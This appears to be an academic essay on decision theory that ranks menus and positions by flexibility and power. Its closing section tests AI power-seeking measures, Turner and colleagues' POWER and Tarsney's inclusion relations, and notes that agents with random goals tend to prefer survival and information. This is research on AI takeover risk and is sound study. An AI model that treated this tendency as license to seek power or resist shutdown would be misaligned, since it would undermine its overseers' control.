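For the diner who wants steak with probability 0.9, the steak voucher adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while each dollar on the chicken adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chicken voucher must be worth $9 to match it. For the diner with even chances, a dollar adds 0.05 on either dish, so $1 is enough. These vouchers are too small to change what either diner orders, so they work as bets on the diner's appetite. Doubling the utilities under the steak goal would also double the value of a dollar under that goal, which would violate the assumption about money.

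Dekel and colleagues only sketched this formula and left its axioms to later research. Ahn and Sarver credit Schenone (2010) with developing the approach. The assumption is reasonable for one dinner, but much less so for someone who may turn out to want either a yacht or a monk's life, since money is far more useful for getting the yacht.

Krishna and Sadowski (2010), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, find a yardstick in the diner's later choices instead. Their decision-maker faces a new choice in every period, and an item consists of something to consume now together with a menu for the next period. In the simplest case, which Krishna and Sadowski treat in a later version of the paper, each period's goal is independent of earlier ones. The formula for that case is

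V(M) = the sum over goals s of p(s) × (the highest u_s(dish tonight) + δ × V(menu tomorrow) on the menu),

where δ, the discount factor, measures how much the diner cares about tomorrow relative to tonight. V appears on both sides because tomorrow's menu has the same kind of value as tonight's.

If tonight's appetite has no bearing on tomorrow's, a better menu tomorrow is worth the same amount whatever the diner wants tonight. A restaurant can attach that better menu to one dish or another, as with the vouchers, and the diner's willingness to trade one offer for the other reveals the probabilities. Krishna and Sadowski prove that choices of this kind determine the probabilities, the relative stakes and the discount factor. Their result replaces the assumption that some good has a constant value with the assumption that appetites are unrelated over time. In its simple form, the new assumption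 fails if a person acquires one goal and keeps it for life, because the value of tomorrow's menu then depends on today's goal. The later version allows some persistence in tastes by letting them depend on observable states of the world.

### Menus that depend on observable events

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, considers a retailer who is negotiating a supply contract. Tomorrow the retailer will know whether demand is high or low, but nobody else will, so the contract can't depend on demand. It can depend on a published measure of consumer confidence, and may let the retailer choose from one range of quantities if confidence is high and from another if it is low. A contract g therefore assigns a menu g(i) to each observable event i, and its value is

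V(g) = the sum over events i of φ(i) × [the sum over goals s of p_i(s) × (the best u_s in g(i))].

Here φ(i) is the probability of event i, and p_i(s) is the probability of goal s if event i occurs. The added assumption is that events can change the probabilities of the goals but not the stakes.

Suppose evenings are equally likely to be cold or hot, and the diner chooses between restaurants whose menus depend on the weather. From the diner's choices, we can infer the product of probability and stake for each goal on each kind of evening.

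| | Steak goal | Chicken goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cold evening | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| Hot evening | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The averages are the weights we already had. Let the unknown stakes be a for steak and b for chicken. Dividing each product by its stake gives a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1 on both kinds of evening:

1.44/a + 0.04/b = 1

0.36/a + 0.16/b = 1

The only solution is a = 1.8 and b = 0.2. The diner wants steak with probability 0.8 on cold evenings and 0.2 on hot ones, or 0.5 overall. Stakes of 1 each are impossible, because the probabilities on a cold evening would then add up to 1.48.

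If the weather had no effect on the diner's appetite, the two equations would be the same and would have infinitely many solutions. With three goals we would need three equations. In general, each event has its own distribution over the goals. Sadowski proves that, given the probabilities of the events, the choices determine the probabilities of the goals exactly when the number of linearly independent distributions equals the number of goals. He also states this condition as an axiom on the ranking, which says that if adding menu A to menu B is an improvement in some event, there must be an event in which A and B do not tie.

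The lotteries matter here too because they let us vary what a menu offers under one goal without changing what it offers under another. Sadowski notes that Nehring's bets, whose prizes are menus of sure things, don't separate the probability of a goal from how much is at stake under it.

But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the stakes stay constant. The products in the table also fit a diner who is equally likely to want steak or chicken on every evening. This diner's stakes are 2.88 for steak and 0.08 for chicken on cold evenings, and 0.72 and 0.32 on hot ones, so cold weather makes steak matter more to them without making them likelier to want it. Sadowski proves that any ranking that fits a formula in which events change both the probabilities and the stakes also fits one in which events change only the probabilities. The assumption therefore never conflicts with anyone's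 choices between contracts, so those choices can't provide evidence for it. Sadowski grants that a person's true stakes might vary, and notes that others have raised the same doubt about Savage's probabilities.

### Watching what people order

A more direct approach is to go to the restaurant and count. If the diner sometimes orders steak and sometimes chicken from the same menu, Ahn and Sarver take the frequencies as the probabilities of the goals:

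the frequency of ordering x from M = the total probability of the goals under which x is the best item in M,

with a separate rule for breaking ties. Frequencies by themselves don't reveal the stakes, since a diner orders steak whether they slightly prefer it or are desperate for it. The ranking of menus supplies the product of chance and stake, and dividing by the frequency gives the stake. If our diner orders steak half the time, the stakes must be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Ahn and Sarver prove that the two kinds of evidence together determine all the probabilities, and also the stakes up to a common unit.

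Ahn and Sarver need two axioms to connect the ranking of menus with the later choices. Under the first, if adding an item improves a menu, the person must sometimes choose that item. Under the second, if the person sometimes chooses an item, adding it must improve the menu, unless the person chooses it only to break a tie. To rule out ties, they check whether the person would still sometimes choose the item after any small enough change to it and to the rest of the menu.

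Someone who never expects to want chicken but sometimes orders it satisfies only the first axiom. Ahn and Sarver represent this person as having failed to foresee a goal. We can find the probability of the unforeseen goal from what they order, but not its stake, because the goal did not influence which menu they chose. Someone who satisfies only the second axiom may pay for options they never use, which suggests that they value freedom of choice in itself.

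Both axioms can hold even when a person has the probabilities wrong. For example, a diner might believe they have a 0.9 chance of wanting steak, with stakes of 1 for each goal, but in fact order it half the time. They foresee both goals and satisfy both axioms. The representation would then assign them a correct belief of 0.5 and stakes of 1.8 and 0.2. Ahn and Sarver's proof makes this adjustment, taking the probabilities from the frequencies and rescaling the utilities to match. So we can treat the result as the person's own view of the future only if we assume that they predict themselves accurately.

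### An experiment with choices between and from menus

Dean and McNeill tested this model by having 239 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, add pairs of three-digit numbers. A Low contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums, a High contract paid 40 cents for 50, and a Flex contract allowed either. Subjects first worked for up to 15 minutes under each contract, in random order. They then chose between pairs of contracts with small payments attached, which showed how much they would give up to get one contract instead of the other. Finally, they worked a fourth session under a contract from one of those choices, picked at random.

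Many people on the platform click through questions quickly, so Dean and McNeill excluded anyone who made plainly inconsistent or dominated choices. That left 124 subjects. With the contracts above, 35 percent of them would pay for Flex over both Low and High, while 6 percent preferred a contract with fewer options. The 48 percent who strictly preferred flexibility include people who did so only when the lower target was 15, 10 or 5 sums.

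Subjects' preferences matched the way they had worked when assigned the Flex contract.

| Preference | Work under Flex | Share of those with the preference | Share of those without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for Flex over High | Stopped at the 20-sum target | 37% | 9% |
| Would pay for Flex over Low | Reached the 50-sum target | 77% | 42% |

The converse also held fairly well. Of those who stopped at 20 sums, 83 percent would pay for Flex over High, and of those who reached 50, 71 percent would pay for Flex over Low. Leaving out people who were indifferent between all the contracts raises these figures to 96 and 83 percent.

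Each person worked only once under Flex before ranking the contracts, so the experiment can't measure individual frequencies. Dean and McNeill instead pooled people with similar preferences. Treating all 124 subjects as one person gives a rough idea of how the full method would work. On average they would pay 3.9 cents to add the 20-sum target to High, and 24 percent of them used it under Flex. Dividing 3.9 cents by 0.24 gives a stake of about 16 cents. But this treats differences between people as one person's uncertainty, and some of the subjects may have known exactly what they wanted.

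In a second experiment, with 149 people, Dean and McNeill introduced uncertainty themselves. The higher target was 30 sums, 70 sums or an even chance of each. When it was random, subjects learned the target after choosing a contract but before starting work. Of the 61 people who passed the checks, 41 percent preferred flexibility when the target was random, compared with 23 percent when it was 30 and 16 percent when it was 70. This is good evidence that uncertainty makes people want flexibility, although these subjects were uncertain about the job as well as their own tastes.

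Frequencies also overstate the uncertainty about goals if people vary their choices for other reasons. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions several times in a row, after telling them that the questions would repeat, and a large majority still gave varying answers. Their goals probably hadn't changed in between. Some people might mix their answers as a hedge. Adeney (2026) tested several explanations for why people mix between lotteries, and found that under 15 percent of observations fit a taste for mixing, while about 75 percent fit random variation in choice. Random variation suits a method that relies on random choice better than deliberate mixing does, but it could still include mistakes. For example, if a diner ticks the wrong box one time in twenty, we would wrongly infer that she has another goal with a probability of 5 percent.

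### When the uncertainty is about facts

Dean and McNeill also considered whether their subjects wanted flexibility because they doubted they could finish 50 sums in time. They argue against this explanation because few subjects came close to the time limit, and those working too slowly to finish wanted flexibility less often than the rest. Still, people often keep their options open because they don't know the facts, even when they know what they want.

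In Dillenberger and Sadowski (2012), in *Subjective Learning*, a tenant is deciding whether to buy a flat. Its value depends on things the tenant doesn't yet know, such as where the public schools will be. They can buy today, or pay another month's rent and decide when they know more. An option f has a payoff f(k) for each possible state k of the facts, and a menu F is a set of such options. Its value is

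V(F) = the average, over the beliefs π that the person might hold later, of the highest π(1)f(1) + π(2)f(2) + … in F.

Each belief π gives a probability to every state. The average uses the person's present probabilities for the beliefs they might come to hold.

Suppose buying is worth 1 if a school opens nearby and 0 if not, renting is worth 0.5 either way, and the tenant thinks the chance of a school is one half. If they expect to learn nothing in the next month, having both options is worth 0.5, the same as either option alone. If they expect to find out for certain, having both is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If they expect news that will move their estimate to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, it is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. So we can infer something about what they expect to learn from how much they would pay to delay the decision.

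In this setting the ranking does determine the probabilities. The axioms are close to those for menus of lotteries, but they add that an option contributes nothing if another option on the menu yields at least as much in every state. Takeoka proved in 2005 that exactly one probability distribution over the later beliefs then fits the ranking. The beliefs play the role of goals, but we can't rescale them, because doubling the belief "0.8 school, 0.2 no school" would give 1.6 and 0.4, which don't add up to 1. Put another way, an option that yields 0.5 in every state is worth 0.5 under every belief, so it fixes a common scale, as money does in the restaurant example.

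Dillenberger and Sadowski assume that we already know a person's payoffs from each outcome and that these payoffs don't change with what the person learns. This lets them compare people by the information each expects to receive. Person A is at least as reluctant as person B to commit to a single option exactly when B would do at least as well with A's information as with B's own.

*Preferences with Multiple Forecasts* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) extends the model to someone who chooses a menu on behalf of a group. In the paper's example, a government offers job programmes to Alice and Bob, who agree on the present odds but not on how much they will learn before choosing a job. Suppose one programme offers a coding job and a nursing job. Employers will need only one of the two, with even odds, and that job will be worth 1 and the other 0. The other programme offers a clerical job worth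 0.7 for certain. The first programme is worth 1 to Alice, who expects to find out which job employers need before she chooses, and 0.5 to Bob, who expects to learn nothing.

Under a unanimity rule, the government can't rank the two programmes. Nakamura and Yanagita also study a rule under which one programme is at least as good as another if it is so on at least one forecast, which makes the two programmes tie. This rule isn't transitive, because the first programme would also tie with a clerical job worth 0.8, though everyone prefers that job to the one worth 0.7. Each forecast in the set still has its own probabilities, but no single distribution accounts for the group's ranking any longer. Nakamura and Yanagita also describe a procedure for turning such rankings into complete and transitive ones.

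### Weights in a ranking of positions by power

Suppose two people rank positions by power. One thinks that nine agents in ten want to go to sea and the rest want to enter parliament, and gives success at either goal equal weight. The other thinks the two goals are equally common but gives success at sea nine times as much weight. They will agree on every comparison of positions, including positions from which every action is a gamble, so we can't tell from the ranking alone which of them produced it.

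The goal weights we recover from their ranking are therefore not a goal distribution. A critic can fairly say that either person ranks positions as if seafaring had nine times the weight of politics, but can't conclude from this that the person thinks seafaring is the more common ambition.

The extra evidence that works for diners is harder to find here. Money is a poor yardstick because its usefulness depends on the goal, and tomorrow's position has the same problem if agents keep their goals for life. We could estimate how often each goal occurs by observing a population of agents, but those probabilities would come from the agents, and a person could accept or reject them without changing their own ranking of positions. Uncertainty about facts is more promising. If everyone agreed on how good each final result was, and positions differed only in how well they let an agent respond to news,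 the weights would be real probabilities.

We could also put all the goals on the same scale by convention and read the weights as probabilities, but the probabilities would then depend on the convention. Suppose that under one goal a year at sea is worth 1 and a year in parliament or at home is worth 0, while under another parliament is worth 1, home 0.5 and the sea 0. If we scale every goal so that its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, and the two goals have equal weight in the ranking, each has a probability of 50 percent. If we instead shift the utilities under each goal to add up to 0 and then scale them so that their absolute values add up to 1, as Dekel and colleagues did in 2001, the probabilities for the same ranking are 57 and 43 percent. If we make the squares add up to 1 instead of the absolute values, as in the 2007 correction, they are 54 and 46 percent.

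## Consistent rankings that have no goal distribution

The choice of convention matters only if a ranking has goal weights to turn into probabilities, and some consistent rankings of positions have none. We can find these rankings by dropping, one at a time, the conditions behind the expected best choice. We also have to ask whether each resulting ranking is a reasonable way to compare power.

### Comparing positions by containment

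Suppose we rank menu A at least as high as menu B exactly when A contains every item in B. Tarsney compares positions this way when one set of possibilities contains the other. The ranking is transitive and satisfies both of Kreps's axioms, but it isn't complete, because it leaves {steak} and {chicken} unranked when neither contains the other.

Although the rule is defined without goals, it gives the same ranking as unanimity among all possible goals. If A contains B, the best item in A is at least as good as the best item in B under any goal. If A doesn't contain B, some item x is in B but not in A. B is then better under the goal that values x at 1 and everything else at 0, so the goals are not unanimous in favour of A.

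The same holds for closed convex menus of lotteries and goals that obey expected utility. If A does at least as well as B under every goal, no lottery in B has an expected utility above A's support function for any goal, so every lottery in B is also in A.

Ranking menus by containment doesn't require weighting the goals, because weights matter only when goals disagree. But it leaves many pairs of menus unranked. With three items, containment ranks 12 of the 21 pairs. With ten items, it ranks only about 11 percent of the 522,753 pairs.

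We can rank more pairs of menus by consulting fewer goals. Suppose the diner will want either steak or chicken, and the wanted dish is worth 1, the other 0 and fish 0.6. Under both goals, {steak, chicken} is better than {fish}. But the rule in *Rationalizability of menu preferences* leaves these two menus unranked. It starts from a ranking of items, which may be incomplete, and counts A as at least as good as B if, for each item on B, A has an item that is at least as good. Neither steak nor chicken is at least as good as fish under both goals. If no item is at least as good as any other, the rule reduces to containment.

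Koida's *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space* (2018) studies a person who can rank any two menus but ranks one lottery above another only if all their goals agree. Koida's main axiom connects the two rankings by requiring that adding an item improves a menu exactly when no item or mixture of items already on the menu is at least as good as the new one under every goal. Given this axiom and some standard conditions, one set of goals explains both the person's indecision about lotteries and their preference for flexibility. So even if someone won't say whether a year at sea is better than a year in parliament, a set of goals still explains how they rank menus, as long as that ranking meets Koida's conditions.

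The axiom is demanding, however. No mixture of steak and chicken is worth 0.6 under both of the diner's goals, so the axiom requires that adding fish improve the menu {steak, chicken}, even though this diner would never order fish.

Containment lets us compare some agents' power without taking a view on goals: if one agent can do everything another can and more, it has more power. But when each agent can do something the other can't, containment doesn't rank them, and we need some other basis for doing so.

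### Agreement among a set of distributions

A person may know roughly what the goal weights are without knowing exact numbers. Suppose the diner thinks the probability of wanting steak is between 0.55 and 0.9, and ranks one menu above another only if the expected value of the best choice is higher for every probability in that range. These expected values change linearly with the probability, so checking the two ends is enough.

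| Menu | Value if steak has probability 0.55 | Value if steak has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| {steak, chicken} | 1 | 1 |
| {steak, fish} | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| {chicken, fish} | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| {fish} | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| {steak} | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| {chicken} | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The six menus form 15 pairs. Containment ranks six of these pairs, and a single distribution ranks all 15. The range of distributions ranks 13, so the diner is undecided only between {steak} and {fish} and between {steak} and {chicken, fish}.

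In 2007 Kochov proved that dropping completeness from the theorem about menus of lotteries gives rankings of this kind. Moura (2011) states the result in *Preferências sobre Menus Dinamicamente Consistentes*. If a ranking is transitive and monotonic, satisfies independence and a continuity condition, and doesn't tie all menus, then there is a set of distributions over goals such that A is at least as good as B exactly when, under every distribution in the set, the expected value of the best choice from A is at least as high as from B. The theorem was published in *Subjective States Without the Completeness Axiom* (2020). Moura adds a condition under which a person who learns that some goals are no longer possible updates the distributions by Bayes' rule.

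This is a defensible way to rank positions, and perhaps more candid than picking exact weights. It doesn't rely on a single goal distribution, but it does depend on opinions about goals. The diner ranks {steak} above {chicken} only because every distribution in the set gives steak more than half the weight. These opinions disappear only when the set includes every distribution over every possible goal, and the ranking then reduces to containment.

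### When only all three goals will do

Suppose the items a, b and c each serve one of three goals, and a position counts as powerful only if an agent can reach all three items from it. The menu {a, b, c} then ranks above the other six menus, which all tie. This ranking is complete, transitive and monotonic, but it violates Kreps's second axiom, because adding b to {a} doesn't raise its rank, since c is still missing, while adding b to {a, c} does. By Kreps's theorem, no sum over goals with positive weights, or any other strictly increasing aggregator, reproduces the ranking.

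Someone could sensibly rank positions in this way. For example, a fort might have three gates, where a, b and c are the outcomes of repelling an attack at each gate. An enemy who can see which gates the guns cover will attack an uncovered gate, so guns on two gates are no better than guns on one. The garrison will face only one attack, so it needs only one of the three outcomes, but the enemy decides which.

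The three goals behind this ranking are obvious, but they have no weights. A menu's value is its result under whichever goal it serves worst:

V(M) = the smallest, over the goals s, of (the best u_s in M).

This aggregator isn't strictly increasing, because covering a second gate has no effect on the minimum while the third is open.

Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, prove that any utility function that represents a monotonic ranking of menus can take this form. With finitely many items, the proof is short. Let V(S) be a number assigned to each menu S, with higher numbers for more preferred menus. For each S, there is a goal that values the items inside S at V(S) and all other items at the number of the full menu. Under this goal, menu A achieves V(S) if it lies inside S, and the highest possible value otherwise. The worst result for A across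 these goals is therefore the smallest V(S) among the menus that contain A. By monotonicity, no menu that contains A has a lower number than A, and A contains itself, so the worst result is V(A).

These goals, "get something outside S", are the same as in Kreps's proof, but a person who looks only at the worst case doesn't need to assign them probabilities. Gorno and Natenzon describe such a person as extremely pessimistic about their own future tastes.

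Their theorem also applies to rankings that obey Kreps's second axiom. A person who ranks menus by counting dishes acts as if they tossed a coin for each dish, but also as if they expected the worst of these goals. For the menu {steak}, the worst goal is "get something other than steak", which gives the menu a value of 1, the number of dishes on it. So even when a goal distribution fits a ranking, the ranking can also be described using goals without a distribution.

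A defender of hidden distributions could reply that the ranking of forts depends on exact ties, and that guns on a second gate are surely worth something because enemies make mistakes. If every addition helps even slightly, Kreps's second axiom is satisfied automatically, because it restricts only additions that gain nothing. If the three gates are also treated alike, the ranking becomes the count ranking, which is consistent with many goal distributions.

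This reply works for the ranking but not for a score that someone uses to choose between gambles. Suppose a commander scores a fort at 0.01 for each covered gate, plus 1 if all three are covered. Two covered gates score 0.02, while an even chance of one or three scores 0.52, so the commander prefers the gamble. If a menu's score is instead the expected value of its best item, and menus of the same size score equally, each added item raises the score by no more than the one before. Two items then score at least the average of one and three, so no goal distribution can explain the commander's preference.

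The all-three ranking is a strong counterexample if power means being able to meet any demand an opponent makes. It is less convincing if power means how likely an agent is to get what it wants, because an agent that can reach a and b is more likely to succeed than one that can reach only a, unless nobody ever wants b.

### Sums with negative weights

Even the original fort ranking can be written as a sum over goals if some weights may be negative. By Gorno's theorem, this is true of every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many menus. Suppose the full menu scores 1, and every other menu scores 0, as does having no menu. Removing a from the full menu lowers the score by 1, so the goal "get a" has a weight of +1, and the same goes for b and c. Removing both a and b also lowers the score by 1, so "get a or b" has a weight of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, as do the other two-item goals. Removing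 everything lowers the score by 1 too. The weights of the smaller goals add up to 3 − 3 = 0, so "get a, b or c" has a weight of +1.

| Items on the menu | From single-item goals | From two-item goals | From the three-item goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Two | +2 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| Three | +3 | −3 | +1 | 1 |

The negative weights mean only that the three items are worth more together than separately. Taken literally, they would describe a commander who wants a, wants b, and would also prefer not to get either of them, and no commander thinks like that.

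A negative weight means something different for the diner on a diet, because it falls on the single-item goal "get cake". Such a weight shows that the person would be better off without the item. This cannot happen in a monotonic ranking, where losing an item never raises the score.

The signed sum is harder to treat as a mere formal convenience once menus contain lotteries. In a 2010 version of the paper, Gorno proved that any complete and transitive ranking of menus of sure things extends to a continuous ranking of menus of lotteries that satisfies independence. According to the published abstract, this may fail when we impose further axioms. For example, no extension of the fort ranking can satisfy both monotonicity and independence, because together they imply Kreps's second axiom, which the ranking violates.

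Suppose a menu offers two options, an even chance of a or c and an even chance of b or c. The best available chance of each single item is a half. The best chance of "a or b" is also a half, and the other two-item goals are certain, so with the weights above the menu scores 1.5 − 2.5 + 1 = 0. Adding an even chance of a or b makes the goal "get a or b" certain and lowers the score to −0.5. The commander would therefore have to prefer the menu without the new option, even though they could ignore it.

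If the commander instead values a menu by its lowest chance among a, b and c, the extra lottery leaves the value at 0.5. But this rule violates independence. Although the menus {a} and {a, b} are both worth 0, their 50-50 mixtures with {c} are worth 0 and 0.5, respectively.

The fort ranking is therefore still a defensible notion of power, but its signed sum doesn't reveal what anyone wants. A ranking that puts every larger menu below every smaller one also has such a sum, and nobody would call that a ranking by power.

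### When a longer menu is worse

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer introduced an influential model of temptation in 2001. Let u(x) be how good an item is in the diner's own considered view, and v(x) how tempting it is. The value of a menu is

V(M) = (the highest u(x) + v(x) in M) − (the highest v(x) in M).

The diner orders the item with the highest total of u and v. Passing over the most tempting item takes self-control, which lowers the menu's value. Suppose u is 2 for salad and 0 for cake, while v is 0 for salad and 1 for cake. Then {salad} is worth 2, {cake} is worth 0, and {salad, cake} is worth 2 − 1 = 1, because the diner orders salad but must resist the cake. If v for cake rises to 3, the diner orders the cake, and the two-dish menu is worth 3 − 3 = 0, the same as {cake}.

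The formula gives one goal, u + v, a positive weight and another, v, a negative weight. In *Finite additive utility representations for preferences over menus*, Kopylov (2009) shows how to work out from a ranking how many goals with each sign of weight its representation requires, and uses this to characterise models of temptation, perfectionism and other effects.

People can have reasons other than temptation to avoid options. In Cheung and Wang's model, a doctor expects others to judge each decision in hindsight against the best treatment that was available. Half of the patients are type 1 and half are type 2, and the treatments have the following values.

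| Treatment | Type 1 patient | Type 2 patient |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

Before choosing, the doctor sees a report that puts the chance of type 1 at 0.6 or 0.4, with equal probability. Without the experimental treatment, the doctor uses the established one after a favourable report and the standard one otherwise, for an average result of 6. Perfect hindsight would give an average of 8, so the average shortfall is 2. With the experimental treatment available, the doctor uses it after a favourable report. The average result rises to 6.5, but perfect hindsight would now give 10, so the shortfall rises to 3.5. If each unit of shortfall lowers a menu's value by K, the menu is worth 6 − 2K without the experimental treatment and 6.5 − 3.5K with it, so the doctor prefers to leave that treatment out when K is more than 1/3.

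People with such preferences can still be consistent. *Dynamically Consistent Menu Preferences* (Higashi, Hyogo and Riella, 2020) characterises people who may want flexibility, commitment or both, and who respond to news about their future goals in a dynamically consistent way. The paper applies these results to models of multiple temptations and of anticipated regret.

But someone can prefer a position without judging that it gives them more power. The doctor could do more for patients if the experimental treatment were available, and would use it, but leaves it out to avoid blame. Likewise, the dieter who resists the cake is happier at the restaurant that serves only salad, but can achieve less there.

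The dieter who gives in is a harder case, because we could say that this person has the power to eat salad only where there is no cake. The only outcome they can bring about is then salad at the first restaurant and cake at the second. Neither of the menus {salad} and {cake} contains the other, so monotonicity does not rank them.

Dekel and colleagues mention strategic reasons for commitment, which raise the same issue. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so the enemy may surrender. Burning the bridge only removes one of the army's options, but it changes the outcomes the army can bring about by removing a safe retreat and adding the enemy's surrender.

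Monotonicity is therefore a reasonable requirement for rankings by power, provided each menu lists the outcomes an agent can bring about, given its own weaknesses and how others will respond. Rankings that violate it describe what people want from a position, which may include protection from temptation or blame.

### Judging a position by the worst case

The diner who puts the probability of wanting steak between 0.55 and 0.9 could rank every menu by being cautious, as in the first model of Epstein and colleagues:

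V(M) = the smallest, over the distributions in the set, of the expected best choice from M.

This diner values a menu at the lower of the two numbers in its row of the earlier table. Fish is therefore worth 0.6 and steak 0.55, so the diner ranks {fish} above {steak}, two menus that could not be ranked under unanimity. If the set contains only one distribution, the formula gives the ordinary expected value of the best choice.

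Kreps's theorem also covers the cautious diner when menus contain only sure dishes. The diner ranks these menus in the same order as someone who is certain that the probability of wanting steak is 0.55. More generally, suppose every distribution in the set gives every goal a positive probability. Then a menu's cautious value rises whenever its best result improves under at least one goal and worsens under none. This makes the aggregator strictly increasing, so some sum over goals reproduces the ranking.

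When lotteries are allowed, the cautious diner values a mixture of steak and chicken as a hedge, which violates independence. Therefore, no probability distribution over expected-utility goals can reproduce their ranking by scoring each menu by the expected value of its best option.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, Cerreia-Vioglio (2009) derives a worst-case rule from convexity, which requires that a mixture of two menus is never worse than both of them. He interprets the rule as pessimism and a lack of confidence about future tastes.

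The second model of Epstein and colleagues describes someone who still doesn't fully know their goal when they choose. They receive a signal that leaves several goals open, and pick the item whose worst result among those goals is best. The value of a menu is

V(M) = the average, over the signals, of the highest (worst u(x) among the goals left open) in M.

If the only possible signal leaves both of the diner's goals open, {steak, chicken} is worth 0, because either dish might be the wrong one. {fish} is worth 0.6, and a coin toss between steak and chicken would be worth 0.5.

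On menus of sure dishes, this model also fits Kreps's sum. For each signal, the worst result from each dish is a number, and these numbers form a utility function over the dishes. This diner acts as if they had one goal, under which fish is worth 0.6 and the other dishes nothing. The model's departure from expected utility shows up only with lotteries. The model may still be a useful way to think about power, because an agent that doesn't know its goal can't make full use of its options.

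Ranking positions by the worst case is defensible for someone who wants a guarantee, such as a government planning for emergencies it can't predict. But this rule also requires someone to make judgements about goals, by choosing the set of distributions and putting the utilities under different goals on a common scale. The scale matters because doubling the utilities under one goal can change which distribution is the least favourable.

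We could try to avoid choosing a set of distributions by allowing every distribution over all possible goals. A menu's worst distribution then puts all its weight on the goal the menu serves worst, as in the fort. If each goal is scaled so that its best item is worth 1 and its worst 0, a menu that lacks some item x scores 0 on the goal that values only x. Every menu except the full one therefore scores 0, and if no agent can bring about every outcome, all positions tie. Ranking by containment would leave many of the same positions unranked.

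## Measures of an AI agent's power tested against the axioms

The dieter and the fort show that a consistent ranking need not come from a distribution over goals. The measures of power that AI researchers have proposed are a harder test, because people intend to use them to predict or steer what AI agents do. Each measure compares positions by the lotteries over outcomes that someone can bring about from them, so we can check it against the axioms as we would a diner's ranking of menus.

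### An average over a stated reward distribution

Turner and colleagues study agents that move step by step through a finite number of states. A reward function gives every state a number and plays the part of a goal. Each further step multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. For a reward function R, let V(s, R) be the highest discounted total an agent can collect starting from state s. The power of the state is

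POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of V(s, R) − R(s) over the chosen distribution of reward functions R.

Subtracting R(s) removes the starting state's reward, which the agent gets whatever it does, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

With these adjustments, the measure is exactly the expected value of the best choice. A plan determines how often the agent will visit each state after the first. Discounted and multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ, those visits add up to 1, so they can be treated as the probabilities in a lottery over states. The plan's value is the expected reward from that lottery, and the agent's position is a menu of such lotteries. The measure therefore satisfies all the axioms for menus of lotteries, including independence and monotonicity, provided that some of the reward functions vary across states.

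Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to any of k end states and stay there. It will pick the one with the highest reward. The chance that all k rewards fall below t is tᵏ, so the highest reward averages k/(k + 1). This average is 1/2 for one end state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three, so it ranks these positions in the same order as the count ranking.

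With three possible end states, these scores differ from those of the coin-toss goals only in their unit and starting point, because the second end state again adds twice as much as the third. With four, the gains from the second, third and fourth end states are in the ratio 10 : 5 : 3 for uniform rewards but 4 : 2 : 1 for coin tosses. Someone who used these scores to choose between gambles could therefore make different choices depending on the distribution.

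We can check independence with one of the paper's examples, in which the agent can either stay in state x or alternate between x and a neighbouring state y. For a very patient agent, alternating amounts to an even chance of x or y. The menu is then {x, an even chance of x or y}, which is the even mixture of {x} and {x, y}. Independence requires its score to be halfway between the scores of those two menus, 1/2 and 2/3, which is 7/12. Turner and colleagues' formula for this state, (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), does approach 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

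A different distribution can reverse many comparisons, so the paper's main theorems start from any distribution and cover all the versions of it made by swapping which states get which rewards. If the options at one position include a copy of the options at another, with the states relabelled, then at least as many versions give the first position more power as give it less. For instance, an agent that wants only end state 1 has more power with {1} than with {2, 3}, but in the other two versions of this goal, where it wants only 2 or only 3, it has more power with {2, 3}.

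This vote doesn't require choosing a distribution, but it still weights every version equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others in practice.

### Relations that hold for every symmetric distribution

Tarsney wants claims about power that someone could make while knowing almost nothing about an agent's goals. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has a random utility function over at least three outcomes. The distribution of utility functions must meet three conditions:

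- It is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely they are.
- It is regular, which means that no region of utility functions with positive volume has probability zero.
- The agent almost surely cares about something, so the chance that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

The agent tosses a fair coin if two options are equally good. A claim counts only if it holds for every distribution of this kind.

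| Relation | Position A gives more power than B if | When choosing between A and B, the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A contains every lottery in B and at least one more | is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | B lies inside A without touching its boundary | almost surely chooses A |
| Permuted inclusion | A contains a copy of B with the outcomes relabelled, and at least one more lottery | is at least as likely to choose A |

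Tarsney's Proposition 1 covers the case where A's options include all of B's. Inclusion amounts to every goal ranking A at least as high as B, so no agent prefers B. Some utility function ranks A strictly higher, as do all sufficiently similar ones, and by regularity these functions together have positive probability. A is therefore the more likely choice overall.

Inclusion covers some of the things people expect AI agents to want. An agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, so survival adds lotteries without removing any. Free information works the same way, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

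Proposition 2 gives the stronger result for interiority. A contains every lottery close to an agent's best lottery in B, including one that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so the agent strictly prefers A. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to choose from A instead of B.

Both of these relations avoid goal weights, but they rarely apply to real choices. Permuted inclusion also ignores which outcomes an agent can bring about. On menus of sure outcomes, it ranks menus by their number of outcomes, since we can relabel one menu to fit inside another exactly when the first has no more outcomes than the second.

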